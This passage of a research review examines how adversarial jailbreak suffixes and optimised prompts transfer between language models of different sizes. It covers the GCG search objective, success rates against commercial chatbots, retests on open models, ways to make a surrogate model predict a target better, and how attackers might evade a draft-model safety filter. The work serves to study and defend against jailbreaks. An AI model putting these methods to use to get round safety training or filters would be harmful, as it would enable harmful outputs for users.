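| OPT, 6.7B | 58.72% | 72.39% | 13.67 |

The prompts' gain over the template was nearly twice as large on the largest model as on the source, although accuracy with the prompts was almost 16 points lower, which on its own would suggest poor transfer. The gain on the source is probably slightly inflated, since Wen and colleagues picked the five prompts for their accuracy on that model.

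The prompts in the table come from a search that slightly favoured natural-sounding text. Without that preference, average accuracy was 0.2 to 2.2 points lower on every target, although these differences are within the margin of error. With prompts from an older method, FluentPrompt, the smaller OPT model scored 70.39%, lower than with the template alone.

Wen and colleagues tested only transfer from small models to large ones. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, cite earlier work as showing that prompts from small models transfer to larger ones, while moving prompts from large models to smaller ones makes performance worse. This appears to contradict the Pythia result.

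The earlier work is by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network that writes prompts, rewarding it when the prompt helped a language model classify text correctly. For the transfer test they found two-token prompts on four sizes of GPT-2 and three of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. They then tried every prompt on every model, again with film reviews. (The caption of their chart swaps source and target, but the axis labels and the text support the reading used here.)

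Prompts from the smallest GPT-2, a compressed version with 82 million parameters, were 72.2% accurate on that model and 75.4% accurate on GPT-2 Large. Prompts from GPT-2 Large were 88.1% accurate on GPT-2 Large but only 65.5% accurate on the smallest model. Deng and colleagues suggested that the structures these prompts activate in large models may be less present in smaller ones.

But GPT-2 Large is the better classifier. The smallest GPT-2 reached only 72.2% with its own prompts, so a prompt from GPT-2 Large was unlikely to score near 88% on it. Compared with the target model's own prompts, transferred prompts scored 6.7 points lower when moved from large to small and 12.7 points lower when moved from small to large, so the supposedly successful direction did worse by this measure.

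The two studies therefore conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. The opposite conclusions come largely from comparing the target model with the source model. In these experiments larger models had both higher accuracy and larger distances, even with their own prompts. Since high accuracy is good and a large distance is bad, this comparison makes small-to-large transfer look better in one study and large-to-small transfer look better in the other. The studies also differ in what they measure, since a twin must reproduce the model's whole range of answers, including their style, while a classification prompt only has to make the right one of two words more probable.

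The two sets of results look alike when transferred prompts are compared with the target's own. Across the nine within-family pairs that Deng and colleagues tested, moving prompts to a larger model lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on average, and moving them to a smaller one lowered it by 4.6. Excluding the smallest model of each family leaves four pairs, and the average drops become 3.7 and 5.3 points. Four pairs are too few to establish much, but as with Pythia, moving to a larger model looks bad mainly when the source is very small.

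### A weak model's prompt for stronger ones

The experiment by Lesort and colleagues itself involves more recent models. They used six automatic methods to improve the instructions and worked examples that eight models received before solving chess puzzles. They then took the most successful prompt from each of seven models and tried it unchanged on the others. (The eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, did best with the original instruction and had no new prompt to pass on.)

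Of the 49 combinations of source and target, 31 improved accuracy, 16 reduced it and two made no difference. The most portable prompt came from Jev 1.13, which solved only 7.3% of the puzzles before optimisation. This prompt raised the accuracy of all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved most, from 14.49% to 17.59%, which was higher than its 16.28% average with the best method run on DeepSeek itself.

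Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was the strongest model after optimisation and gained the most from its own optimised prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven other models worse. A large gain on the source model can evidently come from fitting the prompt to that model's quirks. Jev may have had fewer quirks to fit, because it chooses from a list of legal moves and never has to format an answer, whereas the others lose marks for wrongly formatted answers.

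These results are compatible with better transfer from weak models to strong ones, but they don't isolate the effect of size. The models come from different companies, and a low chess score does not imply a small model. Lesort and colleagues also found the expected pattern in only a few cases. Many of the improvements were small, and with 49 tests at the 5% level, two or three would look significant by chance even if no prompt helped.

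### Can a small model give warning?

Large-to-small transfer could be useful for defence. If prompts that get past a large model's safety training also work on a tiny one, a company could run each prompt through the tiny model first and see how it responds. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea.

They applied three jailbreak methods to 50 harmful requests, producing about 30,000 prompts aimed at three models: Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. They then gave the prompts to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters and collected more than four million responses. They used Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise unsafe conversations, to classify the results.

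Transfer depended heavily on the search method. Transfer rates for GCG, which uses gradients, reached 0.88 on the two most susceptible small models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. For AutoDAN, which varies and selects whole prompts, the highest rate was 0.53 and most were below 0.2. AutoDAN prompts written for Phi-3-medium almost never worked on the small models when each model gave a single response.

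Size alone does not explain which small models were susceptible. GCG prompts transferred far less often to SmolLM2-135M than to SmolLM-135M, although the two models are the same size. Differences in safety training could produce such a gap, regardless of the direction of transfer.

Cai and colleagues describe the transfer rate in two ways. Their formula gives the prompts that work on both models as a share of all prompts, while their appendix gives them as a share of the prompts that work on the large model. If 60% of prompts worked on the large model and 45% worked on both, the rate would be 0.45 by the formula and 0.75 by the appendix.

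A bigger problem is that Cai and colleagues do not report how the small models responded to the same 50 requests without any jailbreak. They found that GCG prompts from early in the search transferred about as well as those from the end, which suggests that the small models might often have answered anyway, responding to the request itself and ignoring whatever the search had added.

A warning system only has to detect that a prompt is dangerous, so it doesn't matter whether the small model was tricked or would have answered anyway. In the version that Cai and colleagues tested, the small model writes 20 draft responses and Llama Guard checks each one together with the prompt. The system blocks the prompt if the share of unsafe drafts is above 0.15, which means at least four of the 20. A refusal by the small model also counts as a sign of danger, so the system can work even when the jailbreak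 does not transfer.

The threshold determines how much transfer the system needs. If each draft is unsafe with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of blocking the prompt is

1 − the sum, for k from 0 to 3, of C(20, k) qᵏ (1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k drafts out of 20. This gives 13% when q is 0.1, 59% when q is 0.2 and 89% when q is 0.3. Real drafts for the same prompt resemble each other, so these figures are only a rough guide.

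Cai and colleagues argue that even one unsafe draft in 20 is a strong warning, because harmless prompts almost never produce any. Blocking a prompt if any of its 20 drafts is flagged would catch far more attacks, but if Llama Guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless drafts, the system would block 18% of harmless prompts (1 − 0.99²⁰). In their tests, false alarms under this rule increased with the number of drafts.

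With OPT-125M writing the drafts, the system reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard checking the prompt alone. Almost all of this came from GCG, where the reduction averaged 57%, against 7.7% for AutoDAN. The warning was therefore most useful for the prompts that transferred best. The average reduction was 17.4% compared with Llama Guard checking the large model's full response, but the standard deviation was 44.7%, so the small model probably did worse in some settings. The system detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while checking full responses from Qwen took more than five minutes.

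The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as Llama Guard alone. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests for help with writing, reasoning and general knowledge. A worried parent's questions about poisons, or a security team's questions about malware, would be a harder test of false alarms.

An attacker who knows about the system could also look for prompts that affect the large model but not the small one. Cai and colleagues expect this to be hard because the two models split text into different tokens, but they did not try it.

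### Inputs that only larger models can follow

Some prompts fail on a small model because it cannot do what they ask. A model that has learned almost no Hungarian will not carry out a request in Hungarian, even if it would carry out the same request in English. A small model may also be unable to follow long instructions with many steps, or to do a task that depends on remembering something from several pages earlier.

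The chance that a prompt produces a behaviour is therefore a product of two probabilities:

P(behaviour) = P(model follows the prompt) × P(behaviour, given that it follows)

Suppose a large model follows a complicated prompt 90% of the time and gives a harmful answer in 30% of those cases. A small model follows it only 10% of the time but gives a harmful answer in 90% of those cases. The large model therefore gives a harmful answer on 27% of tries and the small one on 9%. The small model looks safer, but when it does follow the prompt, it is three times as likely as the large one to give a harmful answer.

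This fits Deng and colleagues' explanation of why large models' prompts fail on small ones, though their two-token prompts hardly test it. One could test it by checking separately whether the small model can interpret the prompt, for example with a harmless request in the same form. If it fails on that too, its failure to produce the harmful answer is not evidence that the prompt is safe.

A warning system that uses a small model will miss such prompts unless the small model refuses them or Llama Guard classifies the prompt itself as unsafe. Searching on the small model won't find them either, because a search keeps only prompts that work on the model it runs on. Even if every prompt found on a small model also worked on a large one, the large model could still respond to dangerous prompts that the search could not find.

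## Suffixes found on Vicuna and Llama 2: a claim of wide transfer and its retest

The belief that jailbreaks from small open models also work on large commercial ones comes largely from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023). They searched for suffixes on open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and used them to get ChatGPT, Bard and Claude to answer requests that these systems normally refuse. Wallace and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that inputs made for a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters also worked on one with 375 million, but GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome.

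The next year, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the same kind of adversarial suffix, which they call a "trigger", on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. The suffixes had almost no effect on six of the models. An extended version followed in 2025 as *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

### One suffix for many requests

Zou and colleagues looked for a suffix that makes a model begin its response by agreeing. For each harmful request xⱼ, they wrote an opening yⱼ that agrees and repeats the request. They then searched for a single suffix s that makes all these openings as probable as possible on all the source models m:

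minimise, over s, the sum over all m and j of −log p_m(yⱼ | xⱼ followed by s)

They expected that a model that had started to agree would go on to answer. The opening has to repeat the request because a suffix could also make "Sure" alone very likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

Using many requests at once favours suffixes that also work on new requests, which is what "universal" means in the paper's title. Using several models is meant to help transfer, because a suffix that exploits a quirk of one model will score badly on the others.

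The researchers made three suffixes from the same 25 requests. They made two using the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, with different random seeds, and the third using those two models plus the 7B and 13B versions of Guanaco. All four models are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models, so they are more alike than four independent models would be.

### Success rates on commercial models

Zou and colleagues tried the suffixes on 388 requests that had played no part in the search. These are the percentages that succeeded:

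| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

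(The model in the Claude 1 column is Claude Instant 1. Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ slightly from these.)

The Vicuna and Guanaco row is the closest to a transfer rate for one suffix. The rates in the row above it are slightly too high for that purpose, because they use whichever Vicuna suffix did better on each target. Both rows include any requests that failed on the source models. There were probably few of these, since a suffix that Zou and colleagues made in the same way for Vicuna-7B alone worked on 98% of new requests to that model.

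The last row counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes works. The headline figure of 66% for PaLM-2 comes from this row. This is a reasonable measure of risk, since an attacker can try four suffixes as easily as one, but a poor measure of how well any particular suffix transfers. On GPT-4, the best single suffix succeeded on 34.5% of requests.

The four suffixes also tended to work on the same requests. If their successes on GPT-4 had been independent, three of them alone would have covered

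1 − (1 − 0.345)(1 − 0.291)(1 − 0.242) = 65%

of the requests, yet all four together covered only 46.9%. Some requests were evidently much easier to get answered than others, whichever suffix came with them.

The PaLM-2 column also needs correcting, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight responses per input and counted a success if any of them was harmful. For GPT and Claude, they set the temperature to zero and took one response. A rate of 36.1% over eight tries could mean that PaLM-2 answers the same 36.1% of requests on every try and never answers the rest, or that every request has a 5.4% chance on each try, since 1 − (1 − 0.054)⁸ is about 36%. The rate for a single try could be anywhere between 5.4% and 36.1%.

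On Claude 2, no requests succeeded without a suffix, and four suffixes succeeded on only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had stopped some inputs from reaching the model. If so, the filter partly explains the low success rate.

GPT-4 was more resistant than GPT-3.5 to the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix and to the joined suffix, but not to the better Vicuna suffix. Part of the reason may be unrelated to safety. With the long joined suffix, GPT-4 often failed to parse the input and replied with a request for clarification.

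The suffixes also worked nearly 100% of the time on several open models that the researchers had not used in the search. One of these was Pythia-12B, which has had no training in refusing requests. A plain instruction to begin with agreement worked on it nearly every time too, so the suffixes' success there is not evidence of transfer. Suffixes found on Vicuna-7B alone worked "nearly always" on larger Vicuna models, which is more relevant to model size, but Zou and colleagues give no exact rate.

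### Vicuna as a copy of ChatGPT

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies to users. This is a form of distillation, and Zou and colleagues point out that adversarial images transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. Vicuna may have learned from ChatGPT which requests to refuse and how. If so, a string that stops Vicuna from refusing could also stop ChatGPT from refusing.

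The success rates only partly fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 has the highest rate in three of the four rows with suffixes, as expected. But adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which Vicuna's link to ChatGPT cannot explain. The increase could be due to chance, since there was only one suffix of this kind, or searching on more models may find strings that depend less on any one of them.

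Zou and colleagues suggested making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether suffixes from the copies work better on the originals. One of their charts partly tests this. Suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate on a set of closed models than suffixes from the other sources compared. But the chart averages over all the targets, so the gain may have come from targets other than Claude. Models can also become similar in ways other than distillation, and those similarities may help transfer too.

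### The retest on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues began with the same combinations of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicuna models, and both Vicuna models with both Guanaco models. They made three suffixes for each combination, using 25 requests from a more varied selection than the original collection, in which 25 requests contained the word "bomb". The search ran for up to 24 hours per suffix, and the models answered under greedy decoding.

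Llama Guard judged whether each response was harmful. As a check, the researchers rated 256 responses themselves and compared their ratings with Llama Guard's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. They then scored each suffix by how much it added to the base rate:

gain = share of harmful responses with the suffix − share without it, or zero if this is negative

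With 25 requests, each extra harmful response adds four percentage points. Setting negative values to zero can only raise an average, so it cannot cause a low result.

| Target | Safety training | Effect of suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B | preference optimisation | average gain near zero |
| Gemma, 2B and 7B | preference optimisation | average gain near zero |
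| Starling-7B, alpha and beta | preference optimisation | average gain near zero |
| MPT-7B-Chat | fine-tuning only | some transfer from two of the three combinations |
| Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B | fine-tuning only | transfer from the Vicuna-only combinations |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | fine-tuning only | poor transfer |

(The other three of the 13 models, Guanaco-13B and the two Vicunas, served as sources.)

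Meade and colleagues repeated the test with two other search methods, including AutoDAN. Transfer was again inconsistent, and again poorest on the six models in the first three rows.

### Llama 2, from 7 to 13 billion parameters and back

The researchers then made suffixes on the six resistant models, three on each model and three on each of the three same-family pairs. In the comparison most relevant to model size, suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to transfer to Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues found this remarkable because the two models belong to the same family.

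The failure is much less surprising given how poorly the suffixes worked on the models they came from. The three suffixes from Llama-2-13B-Chat had an average gain of 4.0 points on that model. Two of them produced no harmful responses, so the third must have had a gain of 12 points, or three requests out of 25. These suffixes had so little effect on the 13B model that trying them on the 7B model was hardly a test of transfer.

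In the other direction, the 4.0 points are the direct rate. Even if the three suffixes from the 7B model had failed on all 25 requests, the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 75 tries would have run from 0% to 4.9%, which includes the direct rate of 4%. So an experiment of this size could not have detected a difference between suffixes from the smaller model and suffixes made for the larger one.

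The 7B model's own suffixes also had a low average gain, and the gain varied widely between suffixes. Zou and colleagues had done far better on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests, although their judge was more lenient and their requests were less varied. A more informative experiment would take many suffixes that clearly work on the 7B model, try them on the 13B model, and compare them with the best suffixes found by searching on the 13B model.

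*ASETF* (2024) provides some evidence that suffixes can transfer between these sizes. Suffixes made by a different method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together worked on 32% or 46% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, depending on the judge.

### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern across the 13 models to their safety training. Supervised fine-tuning only trains a model to imitate example answers, some of which are refusals. Preference optimisation makes better-rated answers more likely and worse-rated ones less likely. It uses either reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate scoring model. One possible reason is that imitation teaches a model to refuse but does little to make the harmful answer itself less likely.

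Models that had only had fine-tuning often looked safe on ordinary requests. Meade and colleagues measured how often several of them gave harmful responses without any suffix, averaged over five sets of requests:

| Model | Training | Harmful responses without a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | preference optimisation | 0.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.2% |
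| Starling-7B-beta | preference optimisation | 1.0% |
| Saferpaca-7B | fine-tuning with added safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | fine-tuning on answers written to guidelines | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | fine-tuning on larger models' answers | 20.4% |

After 100 steps of direct search, suffixes gained at least 40 points on the fine-tuned models that the researchers tracked, including DistilLlama2-7B, but gained nothing on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta. Tests on ordinary requests would not have revealed this difference.

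DistilLlama2-7B also provides a test of the distillation argument. Meade and colleagues made it by training Llama 2's base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, much as Vicuna was trained on answers from ChatGPT. They searched for suffixes on 21 single models or combinations, including DistilLlama2-7B. Apart from Llama-2-7B-Chat itself, even the best source produced suffixes with almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Distillation may still help suffixes transfer when the original model is vulnerable, but it is not enough by itself.

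The explanation's weakest point is the one controlled comparison. Meade and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on the same data, one with fine-tuning and one with DPO. The search broke both equally fast, and the average gains were similar. They suggest that the model may have been too small, or the training data too limited, for DPO to work properly. If so, the protection would depend on model size or the amount of training as well as the method. Developers had also had people try extensively to break several of the six resistant models, and this testing could be the real source of their resistance.

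In the retest, the models also had different system messages (text placed before the conversation). Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat received an instruction not to give harmful answers, while Vicuna and Guanaco received a neutral message. This might explain why OpenChat resisted the suffixes despite having had only fine-tuning. It cannot explain all the resistance, because Gemma also resisted and had no system message.

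GPT-3.5 is an exception to the split. OpenAI trained it with human feedback, yet Meade and colleagues confirmed that suffixes transfer to it. They saw little transfer to GPT-4.

### How far the two studies disagree

The studies measured success in different ways:

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Suffixes from each combination of models | one or two | three |
| Length of search | 500 steps | about 1,730 steps on average |
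| Test requests | 388 new ones | the 25 used in the search |
| Judge | refusal phrases, with some human judgement | Llama Guard |
| Main score | best suffix, or any that works | average over suffixes |
| Requests without a suffix | reported separately | subtracted |

The choice of score alone can change the conclusion. If three suffixes have gains of 60, 0 and 0 points, the best gain is 60 and the average is 20. The best gain is useful for finding out whether an attack exists, and the average for estimating how an attacker with one suffix would fare.

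The judge can matter as much. In one example from the retest, a suffix made on one Starling model was tried on the other with a request for help with shoplifting. The response began with "Sure" but then explained how to avoid theft in a store. A judge that only checks for refusal phrases could easily count this as a success.

But these differences do not explain the failure on Llama 2. Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original experiment under its own rules: 500 steps, 388 new requests, the check for refusal phrases and the best of three suffixes. Their results were similar to those of Zou and colleagues on Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and both Vicuna models, but the suffixes did not transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues had named Llama-2-7B-Chat as a target and printed an example of a successful attack on it, but they left it out of their chart of transfer rates. The two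 studies therefore differ mainly in the models they tested.

Much of the original claim still holds. Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco do transfer to GPT-3.5 and to several open models, and Meade and colleagues do not deny that some suffixes can break the resistant models. They call transfer consistent only if suffixes from one source work on a majority of the other models, a standard Zou and colleagues did not need to meet to show that commercial systems were at risk. However, the retest contradicts the expectation that a suffix from a small open model will probably work on any given other model.

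Defenders of the 2023 paper can also object to the 2024 paper's title. Zou and colleagues used "universal" to mean that a suffix works on many requests, and the retest supports that claim. On fine-tuned models, suffixes that worked on the original 25 requests also worked on other kinds, such as requests for hate speech. On four of the models, they worked better on 25 new requests than on the ones used to find them. Meade and colleagues dropped "universal" from the title when they published the later version.

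Another objection is that the searches in the retest ran too long. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to closed models improved in the first half of a 500-step search and then declined, as the suffix began to fit the source models too closely. The retest's 1,730-step searches could have made this worse. The objection is reasonable for the main results, but the repeat with 500 steps also produced no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

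Three suffixes per source may also be too few. Ball and colleagues, including Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, made 100 suffixes for each request and found that some worked on far more requests than others. They still regard transfer as well established, but say that it depends on the model, the request and the suffix. In their tests, suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 1B to the larger Qwen 2.5 3B than the other way round, but the Llama model was also harder to jailbreak, so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

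Transfer rates reported in 2026 are just as uneven. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 5.8% on Gemma-7B to 79% on Mistral-7B for suffixes found by a standard search on Llama-2-7B-Chat. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that strings made on small open models to hijack AI agents did not transfer to GPT-5.

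## Twenty open models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: what predicts transfer

The same suffixes can work on most requests to one model and almost none to another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurements that predict where a prompt will transfer. They compared 20 open-weight chat models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters: seven versions of Llama, seven of Gemma and six of Qwen.

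They took 313 harmful requests and 33 known jailbreak strategies, including role-play, encodings and ready-made suffixes, from the public benchmark StrongREJECT and combined them into 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (helpful and harmful). Because all the models answered the same prompts, and none of the prompts came from a search on any of these models, any of the 20 can act as the source for any other. The source is the model whose scores are used to predict the target's.

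### How strongly a prompt works on the source

Angell and colleagues summarise the ten scores in two ways:

strength on the source = the average of the ten scores

success on the target = the highest of the ten scores

A prompt that scores 0.8 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.08 but a success of 0.8. The target counts as broken if its success is at least 0.5. This test is lenient, because a model that gives a harmful answer on 7% of tries will count as broken about half the time.

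A single answer would have been a poor guide to strength, because the ten scores spanned the full range from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten answers are far too few to catch rare failures.

### How alike two models are

The other predictor compares the models' internal representations. These are the lists of numbers, one per token, that each layer produces as a model processes a prompt. Angell and colleagues took the list for the prompt's last token at a layer 80% of the way through the model.

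Comparing the lists number by number would not work. Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers per token and the 70B Llama models have 8,192, and even in two models of equal width the fifth number need not mean the same thing. But one can ask which prompts each model places close together. For each prompt, the method finds the k other prompts with the nearest representations, separately in each model. Then

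similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) ÷ (neighbour links found in at least one)

Here is an invented example with k = 3 and four prompts from a larger set:

| Prompt | Nearest in model 1 | Nearest in model 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| a poem about rain | poem about snow, song about rain, haiku about the sea | poem about snow, song about rain, why it rains | 2 |
| why it rains | why it snows, how clouds form, what fog is | why it snows, how clouds form, what fog is | 3 |
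| miles into kilometres | pounds into kilos, length of a marathon, 12 times 7 | pounds into kilos, capital of France, train times to Leeds | 1 |
| a soup recipe | bread recipe, salad recipe, shopping list | bread recipe, salad recipe, how to grow leeks | 2 |

Each model has 12 neighbours, and the two models have eight in common. The similarity is 8 ÷ (12 + 12 − 8) = 0.5, although the models share two thirds of their neighbours.

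The real measurement used 10,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with k = 100. If neighbours were chosen at random, two models would share about one in 100, giving a similarity of 0.005. The pairs in the study rarely exceeded 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbours in 100. Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts so that the measure would not simply reflect which requests the models refuse.

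### What the comparison found

Angell and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that did not break it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

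Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the source, and the first and third break the target. Pairing each success with each failure gives four comparisons. The success has the higher strength in three of them (0.9 against 0.6, 0.9 against 0.1 and 0.3 against 0.1), so the AUROC is 0.75.

Across all the pairs, the AUROC tended to rise with similarity. Angell and colleagues show this in a scatter chart without a correlation coefficient, and Angell called the correlation loose in his talk. No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but many dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for good prediction but not necessary.

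The relation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, and they form 15 pairs. Three of the six are successive 70B versions of Llama and two are Qwen models, so four of the pairs match models from the same family. Angell said that such pairs tend to be more similar. A few closely related pairs at one end of the chart could therefore account for much of the tightness, and it would be worth checking whether the relation is as tight without them.

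AUROC can also be high when the transfer rate is low. If 1,000 prompts work on the source and only the ten strongest break the target, the AUROC could be a perfect 1 while the transfer rate is 1%. So the result doesn't conflict with the transfer failures that Meade and colleagues saw on Llama 2, because stronger prompts can still be more likely to break a very resistant target.

Some of the predictability probably comes from general differences between jailbreak strategies rather than from the particular pair of models. If one strategy fails on every model and another works on most of them, then strength on almost any model will predict success on almost any other. This may explain the dissimilar pairs with a high AUROC. One could test this by predicting success on each target from the average strength across all the other models, then checking how much adding the strength on a similar source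 improves the prediction.

The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts asking the model to play a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. Its explanation is that natural language reaches representations that the models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of each model. A simpler explanation may be that some of the 20 models can't read ciphers. In an example from Angell's talk, a model gave a harmless answer to a request written without vowels because it had misread it.

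### Training one model on another's harmless answers

A correlation between similarity and prediction could come from something else that similar models share, such as the same safety training. To test this, Angell and colleagues tried to make a source model more similar to its target. They collected the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the source to imitate them. They also included 5,120 refusals written by the source, because further training like this tends to weaken a model's safety training without them. The source never saw the target's response to a harmful request.

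They did this with three pairs, always with the smaller model as the source:

| Source (trained) | Target (imitated) | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 27B | 0.14, from 0.28 to 0.42 |

In the last pair, the number of shared neighbours per 100 went from about 44 to 59.

They then took the prompts that were strong on the source and calculated their average success on the target. This average rose during training for all three pairs, but only because different prompts came to count as strong on the source. The 10,329 prompts and the target stayed the same, so no prompt could have become more effective against the target.

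An example from the talk shows how this can happen. One well-known role-play prompt worked extremely well on Qwen 2.5 7B and badly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had learned from Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse that prompt too. Suppose 1,000 prompts were strong on Qwen before training. Of these, 300 used the role-play and never worked on Llama, and the other 700 had an average success of 0.5 on Llama, so the average for all 1,000 was 0.35. Once Qwen refuses the 300, they no longer count as strong on Qwen, and the average for the remaining prompts is 0.5. Qwen now predicts Llama better, which is useful to anyone who wants a surrogate, but Llama is as vulnerable as it was before.

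A further experiment could show more because it used new prompts. The researchers searched for adversarial suffixes on each source model before and after its training, and the suffixes from the trained versions worked better on the targets. According to Angell, the improvement was marginal for the smallest models and grew with size, reaching about 50% or more for the larger ones. He suspected that the source's size mattered more than the target's, but three pairs from different families aren't enough to separate the two effects.

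Training a model on harmless answers alone can make the prompts found on it transfer better, but this doesn't establish that similarity causes transfer, because the training changed more than the similarity score. It also gave the source some of the target's wording and patterns of refusal, and the search looked for suffixes that would elicit texts the trained source had written. Those texts probably resembled the target's own writing more closely, which might help a suffix work on the target. Similarity also jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at only one layer.

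An audience member at the talk asked whether the change in safety came from the particular model that Qwen imitated or from the extra training itself. Angell answered that he did not have enough evidence to tell. Training the source on a third model's answers would be a good control. If suffixes then worked equally well on the original target, resemblance to that target would not be the reason.

Meade and colleagues' DistilLlama2-7B is an awkward case for the causal claim because its suffixes barely affected the model it had learned from. Another objection from the audience may explain this. A model will represent ordinary prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, even though only the trained version refuses harmful requests, so similarity measured on harmless prompts would barely reflect the difference. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test, so finding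 a correlation with them makes the result stronger. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it doesn't help someone predict whether a particular, heavily trained target will resist.

### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues looked directly at the part of the internal state connected with refusal. They built on work from 2024 by Arditi and colleagues, who took the average representation of harmful prompts in a chat model and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

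refusal direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

Adding this direction to the model's internal state made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it made refusals of harmful ones less likely.

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to define three quantities. Refusal connectivity is how far a request points along the direction without a suffix. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces this. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the representation in all other directions.

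Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and harmful prompts average (4, 1) while harmless ones average (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference, (3, 0). A request at (4, 2) has a refusal connectivity of 4 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 12. If a suffix moves the request to (2, 3), its connectivity falls to 6. The suffix push is the drop, 12 − 6 = 6, and the orthogonal shift is 1, because the second number rose from 2 to 3.

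The researchers then used logistic regression on suffixes from four models to relate the three quantities to whether a suffix worked on requests other than its own. The table gives the factor by which the odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. These factors are the exponentials of the published coefficients.

| Suffixes from → tried on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
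|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B → itself | 0.28 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna 13B → itself | 0.01 | 32 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B → itself | 0.25 | 37 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → itself | no clear effect | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.28 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B → Llama 3.2 1B | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

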